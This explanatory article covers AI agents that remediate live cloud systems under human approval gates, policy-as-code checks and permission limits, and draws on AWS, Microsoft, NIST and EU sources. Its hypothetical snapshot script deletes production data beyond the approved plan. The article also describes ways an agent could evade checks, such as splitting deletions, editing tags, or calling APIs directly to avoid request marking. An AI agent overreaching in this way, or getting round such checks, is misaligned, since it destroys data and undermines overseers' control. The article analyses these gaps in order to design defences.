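# Automated Remediation by AI Agents Under Human Oversight and Policy Checks

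## How an approved plan becomes a change to a live system

Automated remediation uses software to fix faults, security weaknesses or policy breaches in running computer systems. Until recently, that software was usually a script an engineer had written in advance for an expected problem. A large language model can now write the script from a description of the fix in ordinary language. An AI agent, a program that lets a model choose its next step and use tools such as a command line, can then run the script. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft both sell agents that make changes to their customers' cloud systems.

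Usually, someone with authority first approves a description of the fix, which becomes the approved plan. The model then writes the generated change, which is the script, command or configuration edit that carries out the plan. Much of the debate about automated remediation concerns how the generated change can differ from the approved plan.

### Live systems and the tools that change them

A live system, or production, is one that real users or other services depend on now, such as the database behind a shop's checkout. Many organisations also keep a staging system, a near copy of production where engineers rehearse changes and where a mistake may waste their time but doesn't disrupt sales. Write access is permission to change a system, as opposed to only reading from it.

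People who look after live systems often work from runbooks, which are written or scripted procedures for known problems, such as "if memory on the payment server passes 90 per cent, save the logs and restart it". Agents can follow runbooks too. In a post on Microsoft's community site, one engineer described giving the company's Azure SRE Agent a plain-text runbook of routine diagnostic steps. The agent ran the steps, collected the evidence and emailed it.

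*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to apply a fix to a cloud system: a code library, a command line, a web portal, and infrastructure as code. All four end in requests to the cloud provider's programming interface. With infrastructure as code, an engineer writes a file describing the servers, networks and permissions that should exist, and a tool works out the steps. If the engineer changes "3 servers" to "5 servers", the tool builds two more.

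The control plane is the shared layer of a system that directs the other parts, handling matters such as traffic routing, scaling and alerting. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, can be told to keep ten copies of a program running, and controllers in its control plane start another when a copy dies. A bad change to the control plane tends to have a large blast radius, meaning that it can affect much of the system and many users at once. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in the running of online services, notes that the interfaces used to inspect routes in a service mesh, a layer that carries traffic between programs, can also change them. An agent that only needs to look at routes may therefore hold a tool that can also redirect customers, so Zhao, Qian and colleagues insist on keeping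 read access and write access separate.

Because changes can go wrong, engineers also use previews and rollback. A preview is a dry run that lists what a change would do, for instance "two servers to add, one to destroy". Rollback returns a system to its state before the change, as when engineers put last week's release back after the new one fails. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* advises customers to keep changes small so that recovery takes less time. But *Recover from failed changes*, an older AWS white paper, warns that "Not all changes are reversible." The plainest example is deleting the only copy of some data, which no rollback tool can undo.

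### From alert to verified repair

Zhao and colleagues use a payment service as their worked example. A new release keeps objects in memory and never discards them. Memory fills, the program stalls while it tries to free some, and payment calls slow down. The checkout program responds to slow calls by trying again, and the extra traffic makes everything slower still, until the service misses the speed its operators have promised. A repair with an agent would run roughly like this:

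1. Monitoring software detects that payments have slowed past the agreed limit and raises an alert.
2. The agent looks for a cause. It queries memory readings, logs and the history of releases, and proposes that the latest release is to blame.
3. The agent writes a plan, "return the payment service to the previous release", and a person approves it. A plan from AWS's agent, as AWS describes it, contains the actions that should resolve the incident, a way to validate success and a way to revert.
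4. A model turns the plan into a generated change, in this case a command that names a service and a version.
5. Software checks the change. It may test whether the agent has permission, compare the change with the organisation's written rules (a policy check) and produce a preview. An approval gate, where the change waits for a person to accept or reject it, can stand here as well.
6. The agent or a deployment tool runs the change on the live system.
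7. Someone or something verifies the result. The command may have finished without an error while payments are still slow, so the test has to look at the service.

A language model can now do most of the steps on this list, with detection the main exception. Zhao and colleagues judge that specialised statistical models remain preferable for constantly scoring measurements, and that language models add more once there is an alert to interpret. They also want ordinary software to keep doing the checks at step 5, because a command can be executable and still unsafe. They recommend querying the preconditions, analysing what depends on the target, previewing the change, approving it according to risk, running it on a limited part of the system, then testing the outcome and rolling back if the test fails. Because the preview comes before the approval, the approver sees what the change would do,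 whereas in the seven steps above, without a gate at step 5, the approver has seen only a sentence describing it.

Commercial agents follow much the same path. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* gives the pattern for Azure SRE Agent as diagnose, identify an action, check permissions, execute or propose, and verify. In its example, an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory on a production service. The agent finds that memory has risen to 94 per cent over two hours, that there was no recent release, and that a restart fixed a similar incident in January. It proposes a restart, which the engineer can approve or deny. The engineer approves, memory falls to 42 per cent, and the agent marks the incident as resolved.

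Whether the incident is resolved depends on how verification is defined. Zhao and colleagues point out that in their payment example, a restart may reduce the delay for a while without fixing the fault. The same may be true of a service whose memory climbs for two hours with no new release and which has already needed one restart for a similar problem. The restart did what the approver agreed to, but it may need to be repeated.

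### Recommending a script, writing one, running one

Reports of "AI remediation" often fail to distinguish three abilities with quite different risks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) separate them in a survey of 183 papers published between January 2020 and December 2024. In command recommendation, a model picks from existing scripts. In script generation, it writes a new script for the fault. In automatic execution, it writes the script and runs it without a person intervening.

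When a model recommends an existing script, an engineer has presumably read and used that script before, so the likely errors are choosing the wrong script or filling in the wrong server name. A new script hasn't been read or used before, so its logic may contain errors that nobody has noticed. Automatic execution removes the time in which a person might have spotted a mistake in the script, though it doesn't add any new kind of mistake to it.

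At the end of 2024, Zhang and colleagues found little work on automatic execution and considered its practical value unproven. Products have since moved quickly. AWS released its DevOps Agent as a preview on December 2, 2025 and for general use on March 31, 2026. According to AWS's *What's new* page, the agent became able to create and modify resources on August 25, 2026, though this is off by default. By December 2 of that year, according to AWS's *Document history*, the documentation (which now also uses the name AWS Ops Agent) covered running a whole mitigation plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling back its changes. If its permissions allow, Microsoft's agent can run any Azure command-line operation except those in a few prohibited groups, such as deletions.

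### Levels of authority

An agent's authority to act is separate from its capability. Zhao and colleagues grade authority by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. Their scale has five levels, the lowest of which is purely analytical software.

| Level | What the system does | What a person does | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analysis | Scores or ranks data that someone supplies | Interprets the result and acts | Valid data, calibrated scores |
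| L1, advice | Retrieves, explains and recommends | Selects the evidence and carries out every action | Sources and stated uncertainty |
| L2, read-only investigation | Chooses its own queries and follows them up | Approves conclusions and every change | Read-only tools, budgets, an audit record, a rule for stopping |
| L3, supervised operation | Prepares or runs a limited action that a person has explicitly approved | Authorises the action | Preconditions, preview, approval, rollback |
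| L4, bounded closed loop | Detects, investigates and runs reversible actions from a pre-approved range | Sets the policy and reviews exceptions | Limits on actions, trials on a small part of the system, outcome tests, a kill switch |

A better model does not move a system up this table. An L2 investigator stays at L2 until someone gives it write access, however good its diagnoses become. Only two of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited had used write access.

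The commercial settings fit the table only loosely. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes a Review mode, in which a person approves or denies each write to Azure infrastructure, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and reports afterwards. Review mode is close to L3. Autonomous mode resembles L4, but L4 limits the agent to reversible actions from a pre-approved range, whereas in Autonomous mode the agent can take any action its permissions allow, except for prohibited commands. An organisation that grants broad permissions and switches to Autonomous mode therefore has a closed loop with few limits on what the agent can change.

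An agent with permission to reach a resource may still need approval before acting on it, depending on its mode. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and makes it the agent-wide default, but an individual incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode unless someone changes it.

The levels record whether a person decided, but little about what that person was looking at when deciding.

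### Twelve snapshots or thirty-one

In a hypothetical example, a company keeps its customers' orders in a production database and has a staging copy for tests. It regularly takes snapshots of both, which are stored copies of a database at one moment. Storage costs are rising, so an agent proposes to "delete snapshots older than 30 days of the staging orders database". An engineer reads the plan, finds it sensible and approves it. On the day of approval, the plan covers 12 snapshots.

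The agent then writes a script. The company's snapshots have names such as "orders-staging-0914" and "orders-prod-0914", and the script amounts to this:

```
for snapshot in all_snapshots():
    if snapshot.name.startswith("orders") and snapshot.age_in_days > 30:
        delete(snapshot)
```

The script's syntax and age test are correct, but it deletes 31 snapshots, including 19 production snapshots that are older than 30 days and whose names also begin with "orders". Those 19 are wrong targets, meaning objects other than the ones the engineer meant. The run is also overreach, an action broader or more destructive than the plan required, and it is irreversible unless the company has copies elsewhere.

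A script that deletes too many snapshots may leave no visible sign of the mistake. It should delete every snapshot the plan covers and no others. The obvious check is to look for any remaining staging orders snapshots older than 30 days, but this tests only the first condition. None remain, so the check passes even though the script has also deleted production snapshots. Customers can still place orders, and the company discovers the loss only when it needs an old copy of the production database.

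The engineer could hardly have caught the problem by reading the plan more carefully, because the plan is correct. It doesn't contain the number 12, which depends on what is in storage that day, and it doesn't specify whether to recognise a staging snapshot by its name, a label or the account that holds it. The script has to specify this, along with smaller details such as whether to count snapshots that someone saved by hand. Ordinary language leaves such choices open and a script can't, so every generated change contains decisions that the plan's approver never saw. The approver has agreed to the plan's purpose, but would have to approve the script to agree to a particular set of deletions.

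A change can have effects the approver didn't expect even when the model makes no mistake. Yang and colleagues describe changing an Azure virtual machine from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper class of capacity. In an infrastructure-as-code file, this is an edit to one attribute, and it exactly matches a plan that says "switch this machine to spot pricing". But Azure can't make the change to a running machine, so the tool destroys the machine and builds another. A person who approved the plan might well assume that the machine would keep running.

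Neither Microsoft's agent nor AWS's would run the snapshot script as a direct action. Microsoft's agent blocks delete and remove commands outright. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) reports from AWS's documentation that its agent will not delete resources even when the operator approves. The example therefore applies to organisations that build their own agent and give it a command line and a role that permits deletion. But a script that picks its targets by the prefix "orders" could also restart the wrong servers, and a ban on deletion would not prevent that.

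Both companies have also moved approval closer to the change. The operator approves each write operation just before AWS's agent performs it, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for only that operation and the resources involved. Takayama tried this on a demonstration system with two deliberate faults. The agent produced a plan to fix a missing firewall rule but could not carry it out, because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. It also asked for approval to fix a missing network route, and once Takayama approved, the route appeared and the application recovered.

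AWS has also published a design in which its operations agent writes the plan and a separate coding agent edits the infrastructure file. The coding agent submits its edit as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read line by line, and a deployment pipeline applies it only after a developer approves it. In either arrangement, the approver can judge something more specific than a sentence about staging snapshots, but still has to notice if a name or a filter is wrong.

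There are four main views on how to govern generated changes. The first is that a person should approve every change before it runs. The second is that written rules should check every change automatically, since fatigue doesn't affect software. Some engineers would instead let agents choose only from a fixed set of actions that people have built and tested. Others would let agents act alone, provided that the system can undo whatever goes wrong. The disagreement is over four questions of fact: whether agents make only the change that a person approved or, like the snapshot script, a broader one; which safeguards would have prevented the recorded accidents; whether reviewers catch the bad changes they see; and whether automated repairs work well enough to justify giving agents write access.

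## The view that a person should approve every change

On this view, a person should review and approve every generated change before it reaches a live system. Software developers already review each other's code this way, and companies that sell agents often start from the same rule. In one walkthrough, AWS has two of its agents work together to investigate faults and write fixes, but insists that "a human makes the final deployment decision".

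People know things about their organisation that no system records. Suppose that in the snapshot example, the company's lawyers have asked by email for every copy of last spring's orders to be kept because of a dispute. The agent can't read the email, no label on the snapshots mentions the request, and nobody has written a rule about it. A policy check would allow the deletion, but an engineer who remembers the email would stop it.

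An engineer who knows the system can also catch a wrong diagnosis. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says the company's model is very good at reading logs but still struggles to tell causes from correlations. If the diagnosis is wrong, even a correctly written command will make the wrong repair, and checking the command won't reveal the mistake.

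A person can also ask whoever wrote a plan what it meant, such as whether "snapshots of the staging orders database" includes copies that someone saved by hand. Yang and colleagues propose an interface that prompts such conversations by answering a request with advisory messages. These messages clarify what the user wants and warn of side effects, such as the rebuild that follows a switch to spot pricing.

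Requiring approval also makes a person responsible for each change. If 19 production snapshots disappear, the company can ask the engineer who approved the script to explain the decision, and an engineer who expects that question has a reason to read carefully. But this argument depends on what the approval screen shows, because blaming someone for a deletion it didn't show won't make the next deletion any safer.

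Even Yang and colleagues would let agents handle routine tasks alone and call in a person only when the stakes are high. This would save a lot of time, especially at night, and might keep approvers from getting so tired that they approve changes without checking them. But someone or something must first decide which changes are routine. Deleting month-old staging snapshots sounds like routine work, so a person might never have reviewed the snapshot script.

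### What the approver sees

An approval gate can show the plan, the script, a preview or some combination of them. In the snapshot example, the plan has no error. The script's "orders" filter is wrong, but a reviewer will notice only if they remember that the production snapshots' names also start with "orders". Those names are in the company's storage account but not in the script.

A preview brings the fact to the reviewer. It might look like this:

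```
31 snapshots to delete
   12  staging orders database
   19  production orders database
```

Few engineers who had just read a plan about staging would approve that. Grouping the deletions by database lets the reviewer spot the problem without knowing that the total should be 12 rather than 31. A flat list of names, all beginning with "orders-", would contain the same information, but a tired reader could scroll past it.

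A preview's usefulness also depends on what produces it. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent managing cloud infrastructure show an "intent preview" that lists specific operations, such as draining traffic or rolling back, instead of generalities. Specifics help, but if the agent writes the preview itself, the approver sees only the agent's plan, which may differ from what the script would do. The snapshot agent planned to delete staging snapshots, so its description would probably have repeated that plan. The preview above is useful because software ran the script's own selection against the real storage account and listed the results.

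The approver still needs the other two documents, the plan and the script. Without the plan, 31 deletions from two orders databases might look like an ordinary clean-up. The script is needed because previews can be incomplete. A dry run may list the snapshots but omit a later command that changes how long the company keeps new ones.

### Tying an approval to one change

Once the engineer has approved a change, the system has to make sure that the same change runs. A common method is to use a hash, a short string that software calculates from a text and that changes if even one character of the text does. The gate stores the hash with the approval. Just before the script runs, the software calculates the hash again and stops if the two don't match. An agent that fixes a typo after approval therefore has to submit the change for approval again. The single-operation credentials of AWS's operations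 agent have a similar effect.

People often approve something broader than one exact change. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, asks its user before it runs most commands. According to Kiro's *Simplified Agent Creation, Granular Tool Trust and Session Settings*, the user can choose to trust the exact command, the same command with any arguments, or the base command with wildcards. If the command deletes the snapshot "orders-staging-0914", trusting the exact command exposes only that snapshot, while trusting it with any arguments exposes every snapshot that the agent's credentials can reach, including all the production ones.

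Kiro closes some of the gaps that such patterns leave. According to its documentation, it splits a chain of commands and checks each one, so permission to run a project's tests doesn't extend to a download command added after a semicolon. Recent versions also block any command that the software can't parse well enough to check, and prompt the agent to rewrite it. The user can't approve the command unchecked. This seems right, since a command too complicated for the software to parse is unlikely to be clear to a person reading it at 3 a.m.

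A script's effects can change after approval even if its text doesn't. Suppose the agent has corrected the snapshot script so that it selects only staging snapshots, and the engineer approves a preview with 12 deletions. The company takes one staging snapshot a day. If the script runs three days later, three more snapshots will have passed the 30-day limit, and it will delete 15. The hash still matches because the text is the same, but the engineer never saw three of those names. To prevent this, the gate can tie the approval to the list of 12 snapshots, or the software can produce a second preview just before the run and stop if it differs from the first. Terraform, a widely used infrastructure-as-code tool, has a similar safeguard. It can save a preview as a file and apply it later, but it rejects the file if Terraform's record of the infrastructure has changed since the preview.

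An expiry time is a cruder protection against the same problem. Kiro trusts a pattern for a whole session, which is convenient but unrelated to how long the facts behind the approval stay true. Approval to restart a server during an incident might reasonably expire within minutes, because by then the server may have recovered or a colleague may have moved customers onto it. Approval to edit a template that nobody else is touching could last for days. A gate could also address the cause directly by cancelling an approval whenever a resource on the approved list changes.

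### Keeping the author and the approver apart

People who check their own work tend to see what they meant to write, so organisations often require one person to write a change and another to approve it. This rule, called separation of duties, also stops a dishonest employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, from pushing a change through alone.

With an agent, it is less obvious who the author is. An engineer who asks an agent to clear out old snapshots and then approves the resulting script didn't write it, but may have supplied the assumption behind it. For example, an engineer who believes that every snapshot starting with "orders" belongs to staging could put that belief in the request and then see nothing wrong with a script that selects snapshots by that prefix. A colleague who looks after the production database would be a much better reviewer.

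Using a second piece of software as the reviewer raises a similar problem. AWS says its Ops Agent can automatically review every pull request. A customer could therefore use the same product to diagnose a fault, write the plan for fixing it and review the code another agent wrote to carry out that plan. The review might well catch slips in the code, but it would be less likely to catch a mistaken diagnosis if it started from the same account of the incident.

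The separation also needs technical enforcement. If an agent can merge its own pull request or edit the settings that require approval, only its own good behaviour stops it from making unapproved changes.

### Two workflows at Amazon

The AWS walkthrough automates almost everything up to the gate. When an alarm goes off, AWS DevOps Agent investigates and produces a mitigation plan. The completed plan triggers a small program that fetches it and puts it in a queue. Nobody approves the plan at this point. When the plan reaches the queue, it starts Kiro CLI, the command-line version of Kiro, in a temporary build environment, with a prompt that another script has made from the plan. Kiro edits the application's code or its CloudFormation template (AWS's form of infrastructure as code) on a feature branch, a separate line of edits that doesn't affect the live system.

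Kiro would normally stop to ask for permission. Here it runs in headless mode, with no terminal where anyone could answer, so the design approves its reading, writing, searching and shell tools in advance. AWS says this follows least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs. That description is generous, because a program with a shell can run almost any command. The build environment's permissions set the actual limit. If an organisation gave that environment production credentials, a shell command could change production before anyone had seen a pull request.

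A steering file, which contains standing instructions for Kiro, sets the scope of each repair. Kiro may change at most three files, may not add files or dependencies, and may not delete anything. If the prompt is ambiguous, Kiro should change nothing. Because a model may fail to follow instructions, ordinary software checks Kiro's edits before they leave the build environment. It counts the changed files, looks for edits to protected files, and tests whether the Python and YAML are well formed. AWS lists no check for deletions or for whether the edit would carry out the plan.

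No person is involved until the pull request. The request's title is the mitigation action, and its description contains the agent's reasoning and the identifiers that link the change to the incident. A developer reads the edited lines and decides whether they are correct, limited to the problem and safe to deploy. Merging the approved request starts the deployment. The developer therefore approves the plan and the generated change together.

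This has an advantage over approving a sentence and trusting a model with the rest, because the reviewer can compare the two. But the walkthrough doesn't include a preview, so a developer reviewing the switch to spot pricing would have to know already that the machine was going to be rebuilt. CloudFormation can produce a preview, called a change set, and an organisation that copied the design could add one to the pull request fairly easily.

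The team that runs Kiro's own servers has a person take over much earlier. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that works out whether an alarm is real, what has broken and which customers are affected. At 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, an alarm indicated that a model's responses were stalling partway through. Within 14 minutes, the agent had posted a diagnosis with its evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it, decided what to do, and typed a one-sentence instruction to escalate the problem or deal with the bug.

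Reads make up 96.9 per cent of this agent's tool calls, and Somarouthu holds that the team can put gates on the rest. The agent reaches the team's AWS accounts through read-only credentials, so it can't restart a service or change a setting in them. It doesn't choose between the possible responses to an incident. It can draft a new playbook after an unfamiliar fault, but a person reviews the draft. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a setup kit that also gives a team a read-only agent.

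The 96.9 per cent figure is the share of the agent's calls that only read data. It doesn't measure the risk of the remaining calls, about one in 32, because posting a comment on a ticket and deleting a database would each count as one call. The read-only credentials protect production here, and they would do so just as well if the agent spent half its time writing comments. The account also comes from a team describing a product that its company sells.

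Both designs put people in charge of the agents' instructions as well as their output. In the first, Kiro may not edit the steering file or the files that define the pipeline. In the second, engineers review the agent's configuration and playbooks as they would review code. An error in these files can affect every later incident, so changes to them arguably need stricter review than any single repair. Somarouthu admits that the pipeline for capturing engineers' corrections, which the team stores and feeds into all future sessions, once accepted whatever text was pending.

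### What standards and law require

Rules about who may change a computer system are much older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of safeguards for federal systems, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), which many private companies also use. Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control, review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it with security and privacy in mind, record the decision, and keep records of the changes it makes. Another control, CM-4, requires an analysis of a change's likely impact before anyone makes it. NIST's discussion of CM-3 includes changes that remediate vulnerabilities, so a change isn't exempt just because it fixes a security problem.

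CM-3 is still a weaker rule than "a person approves every change". The organisation chooses which types of change to control, and might leave out restarts. The control sets no expiry for approvals and doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the author. NIST gives change advisory boards as an example of how organisations review changes, but a board that meets weekly can't approve an urgent repair to a payment service that fails between meetings. The board might approve a category of repair in advance, but then nobody reviews the particular change.

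An addition to CM-3, called CM-3(1), requires automated mechanisms that block a change until the designated approvals arrive and flag any proposal that has waited too long for a decision. CSF Tools' *CM-3* lists this addition only in NIST's high baseline, the set of controls for systems whose failure would do the most damage. FedRAMP is the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, and its *Configuration Management* assigns CM-3 to the Class C and Class D baselines but CM-3(1) only to Class D. Another NIST control, CM-5(4), requires dual authorisation, which means that two qualified people must approve changes to components the organisation selects. No FedRAMP baseline includes it.

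The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under this rule, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its amended form, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

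Article 14 requires people to approve an action in advance only for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that acted alone could in principle satisfy the rest of the article if it were well monitored and had a working stop button. Those safeguards might be enough for many faults, but the snapshot script would finish in seconds, and the company would discover the loss much too late to stop it.

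The article probably won't apply to most remediation agents. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It excludes tools for managing trouble tickets or optimising a network, because they have no direct safety function. The guidelines aren't binding, but Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

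The law has since moved in the same direction. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says in its preamble that a safety function means preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property. The provider's stated purpose for a system determines whether it has a safety function, and systems meant solely for automation or service efficiency don't qualify. The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. Article 14 will apply to critical infrastructure from December 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Even after that date, a company whose agent restarts customers' servers to keep a service fast probably wouldn't need a person to approve the restarts beforehand under the article.

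## The view that written rules should check every change automatically

On this view, software should test every generated change against an organisation's written rules before the change reaches a live system. People write the rules and review an individual change only when a rule requires their judgement.

A written rule gives the same answer for the same change, whatever the hour and however many changes came before it. Rules are also quick to check. The prototype in *OpenKedge* (2026), a design for controlling the changes that agents make, uses the rule language Cedar, which evaluates a request in less than a millisecond. An agent can make thousands of requests in seconds, as AWS points out, and no engineer could read them all. A rule engine can also record every decision and the rule behind it, whereas a click on "approve" usually doesn't record why someone agreed.

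An instruction in a model's prompt isn't a rule in this sense. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" requests, because they may guide the model but nothing enforces them. In the AWS walkthrough, the ban on deleting is only a request, but Kiro's three-file limit is a rule because software counts the changed files.

### From a proposed change to a verdict

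Engineers call this approach policy as code, because they write the rules in a programming language and can store and test them like any other code. The engine that evaluates the rules can't work from a sentence such as "clear out old snapshots", so other software must first turn the change into structured data. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial for an open-source rule engine, goes through the steps:

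1. Terraform compares the edited file with the existing infrastructure and produces a preview.
2. A command converts the preview into JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field. Each entry gives a resource, its type and the planned action, such as create, update or delete.
3. The engine runs the rules over this data and returns an answer.
4. The deployment software acts on the answer.

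The tutorial's rule scores each change by its blast radius. Deleting a group of automatically scaled servers adds 100 points and creating one adds 10, while deleting a single server adds 10 and creating one adds 1. The engine approves a change if it scores less than 30 and does not alter access permissions. A change that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes, but one that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and fails.

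The structured preview can show effects that are not visible in the file. Scalr's *opa series part 3 how to analyze the json plan* explains that when Terraform will replace a resource, the data lists two actions for it, delete and create. The switch to spot pricing would therefore show up as a deletion, which a rule could stop.

Most policy engines can only allow or deny a change. *OpenKedge* also lets the author of a rule label it for human review, and the system then escalates any change the rule catches to a person. One of its example rules forbids an agent from updating anything a human operator has modified in the past hour, unless the agent has a high enough trust score. During an incident, this could keep an agent from undoing a repair that an engineer had just made by hand.

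### Two rules for the snapshot script

The snapshot script isn't a Terraform file, but a preview of its deletions can serve as the data if it also lists each snapshot's tags, which are labels that people or tools attach to cloud resources. If every snapshot has a tag for its environment, two rules in Rego, Open Policy Agent's language, might look like this:

```
deny contains msg if {
    some s in input.deletions
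    s.tags.environment == "production"
    msg := sprintf("%v belongs to production", [s.name])
}

deny contains msg if {
    n := count(input.deletions)
    n > 15
    msg := sprintf("%v deletions, limit is 15", [n])
}
```

The production rule rejects any change that would delete a snapshot with the tag "production". The count rule rejects any change with more than 15 deletions. The faulty script selects 31 snapshots, 19 of them from production, so either rule would stop it. The production rule would also list all 19, which would make the mistake easy to find.

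The rules catch different mistakes. If the script had selected the 12 staging snapshots and one production snapshot, only the production rule would have caught the mistake. Only the count rule would have caught an error in the age test that selected 31 staging snapshots.

Now suppose the company's backup tool never copied the tags onto the snapshots. In Rego, a comparison with a missing value doesn't succeed, so the production rule rejects nothing. The count rule still blocks the script. But if only three production snapshots had been old enough to delete, the total would have been 15, and both rules would have allowed the deletions.

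A safer production rule would reverse the test and reject every snapshot that lacks the tag "staging":

```
not s.tags.environment == "staging"
```

This version rejects untagged snapshots. It would also block the correct script until someone tagged the 12 old staging snapshots, which is a minor inconvenience. The rule still depends on the tags being correct, and an agent with permission to edit tags could change the result of the check.

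The count rule could block the correct script, which covers one more snapshot each day and would delete 16 if it ran four days after approval. An agent could also get the original 31 deletions past the rule by splitting them into three runs of 10 or 11, because the rule checks each change separately.

### Where a check can sit

An organisation can check the file, the preview, each request that reaches the platform, or each command that the agent gives.

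The earliest check is on the infrastructure file, which scanners such as Checkov read to find settings that break their rules, such as an unencrypted disk. But scanners can give very different results for the same files. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had models write Terraform for 17 scenarios. With detailed security instructions, Claude Opus 4's files had a pass rate of 23.1 per cent with Checkov and 92.5 per cent with another scanner, Trivy. Results also depend on how compliance is counted. Model-written templates in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) passed 75.3 per cent of Checkov's rules on average, but only 8.4 per cent of the templates complied with all of them, so an organisation that blocked every violation would have rejected more than nine in ten.

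A file check also can't detect which snapshots are in storage. A check on the preview can, though according to Open Policy Agent, some values don't exist until the change runs.

The cloud provider tests every request as it enters the platform, whether it came from a file, a script or a person. This is the hardest check to avoid. It suits the production rule better than the count rule, because the snapshot script would send 31 separate requests, each deleting one snapshot.

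A check on each command can take into account what the agent did earlier. In a worked example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent adds a search feature to a small web service and introduces a flaw that would let an attacker run database commands. The tests pass because none of them covers this flaw. When the agent tries to publish the code, the check finds that no security scan has covered the latest edits, so it blocks the command and gives the reason. The agent then runs the scan and has to fix the flaw before it can publish.

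But a command may reveal little about its effects. If the agent saves the snapshot script and then runs it, the command being checked may contain only the file's name. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that works inside the operating system, where it can follow what a script does. In a test on 190 short records of an agent's work, 114 of which broke a rule, it detected 77 per cent of the violations, against 34 to 40 per cent for three systems that check the agent's tool calls. Even this checker would miss the snapshot mistake, because it could detect the script's connection to the cloud provider but not which snapshots the script was trying to delete, so the check at the platform's entrance is still necessary.

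### Permission limits

The simplest rule withholds a permission. If an agent's credentials don't allow it to delete snapshots, no script it writes can delete one, however the script picks its targets. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent "can do anything within its granted entitlements". Customers should therefore base permissions on how much damage they could accept, as well as on the job they want the agent to do.

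Many agents have far broader access than this. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers and concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. People also grant too much access when no agent is involved. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes of data because a download link gave full control of a storage account instead of access to one dataset.

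A developer who connects an agent to AWS may give it their administrator credentials. The agent can then do whatever the developer can, but has no information about which data matters, and the logs may not show whether the developer or the agent acted. Giving the agent a separate identity solves both problems. The security team can also limit that identity's permissions with a permission boundary, which still applies if someone later grants it more.

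Short-lived credentials narrow the access further. An agent can request temporary credentials for one task with an extra policy attached, and AWS then allows only what both the agent's role and the extra policy permit. In AWS's example, the agent can only read data, even if its role allows more, and the credentials expire after an hour.

Rules can also treat a person and an agent differently when they share credentials. AWS runs servers that agents can use to reach its services, and these servers mark every request they pass on. AWS gives a rule that refuses deletion requests that carry this mark but leaves the developer free to delete. However, an agent with a command line can call AWS directly, and the rule lets those requests through because they have no mark, much as the production rule passed the untagged snapshots. AWS acknowledges this gap, which a customer can close only by removing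 the delete permission from the shared role or taking away the agent's command line.

A missing mark can also make a rule too strict. In the same post, AWS gives a rule that refuses any request to its Kubernetes service unless the mark matches a certain server's name. A missing mark matches nothing, so the rule would also refuse engineers who call the service directly. The version in AWS's other post adds a condition that limits the rule to marked requests.

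Permission limits are still coarse. An agent that deletes staging snapshots needs permission to delete snapshots, so staging must be separated from production. Using separate accounts is probably the most reliable way to do this, because a forgotten tag can't move a snapshot into the wrong account.

### SOCpilot: rules for incident response

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) tested policy checks on plans for responding to security incidents. They asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to plan responses to 200 closed incidents from a security team in the financial sector. The models could choose from five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrators' credentials, blocking an outgoing address and restoring a machine. Each model planned for every incident twice, once with the team's rules in its prompt and once without. This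 produced 800 plans, none of which were carried out.

A rule engine then checked the plans. Its rules could require an action in certain circumstances, one action before another (such as collecting evidence before restoring a machine), or approval for an action. The engine repaired a faulty plan by adding the missing step or removing the unapproved one. Only two rules applied to these incidents, and they required approval for isolating a machine and for restoring it, respectively.

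| Model | Plans breaking a rule, no rules in prompt | Plans breaking a rule, rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Putting the rules in the prompt helped GPT-5.2 slightly and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 much worse. Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why. The rule engine removed all 466 unapproved actions, 431 of which were restorations. This is good evidence for enforcing rules outside the model, at least where a rule is as simple as "this action needs approval".

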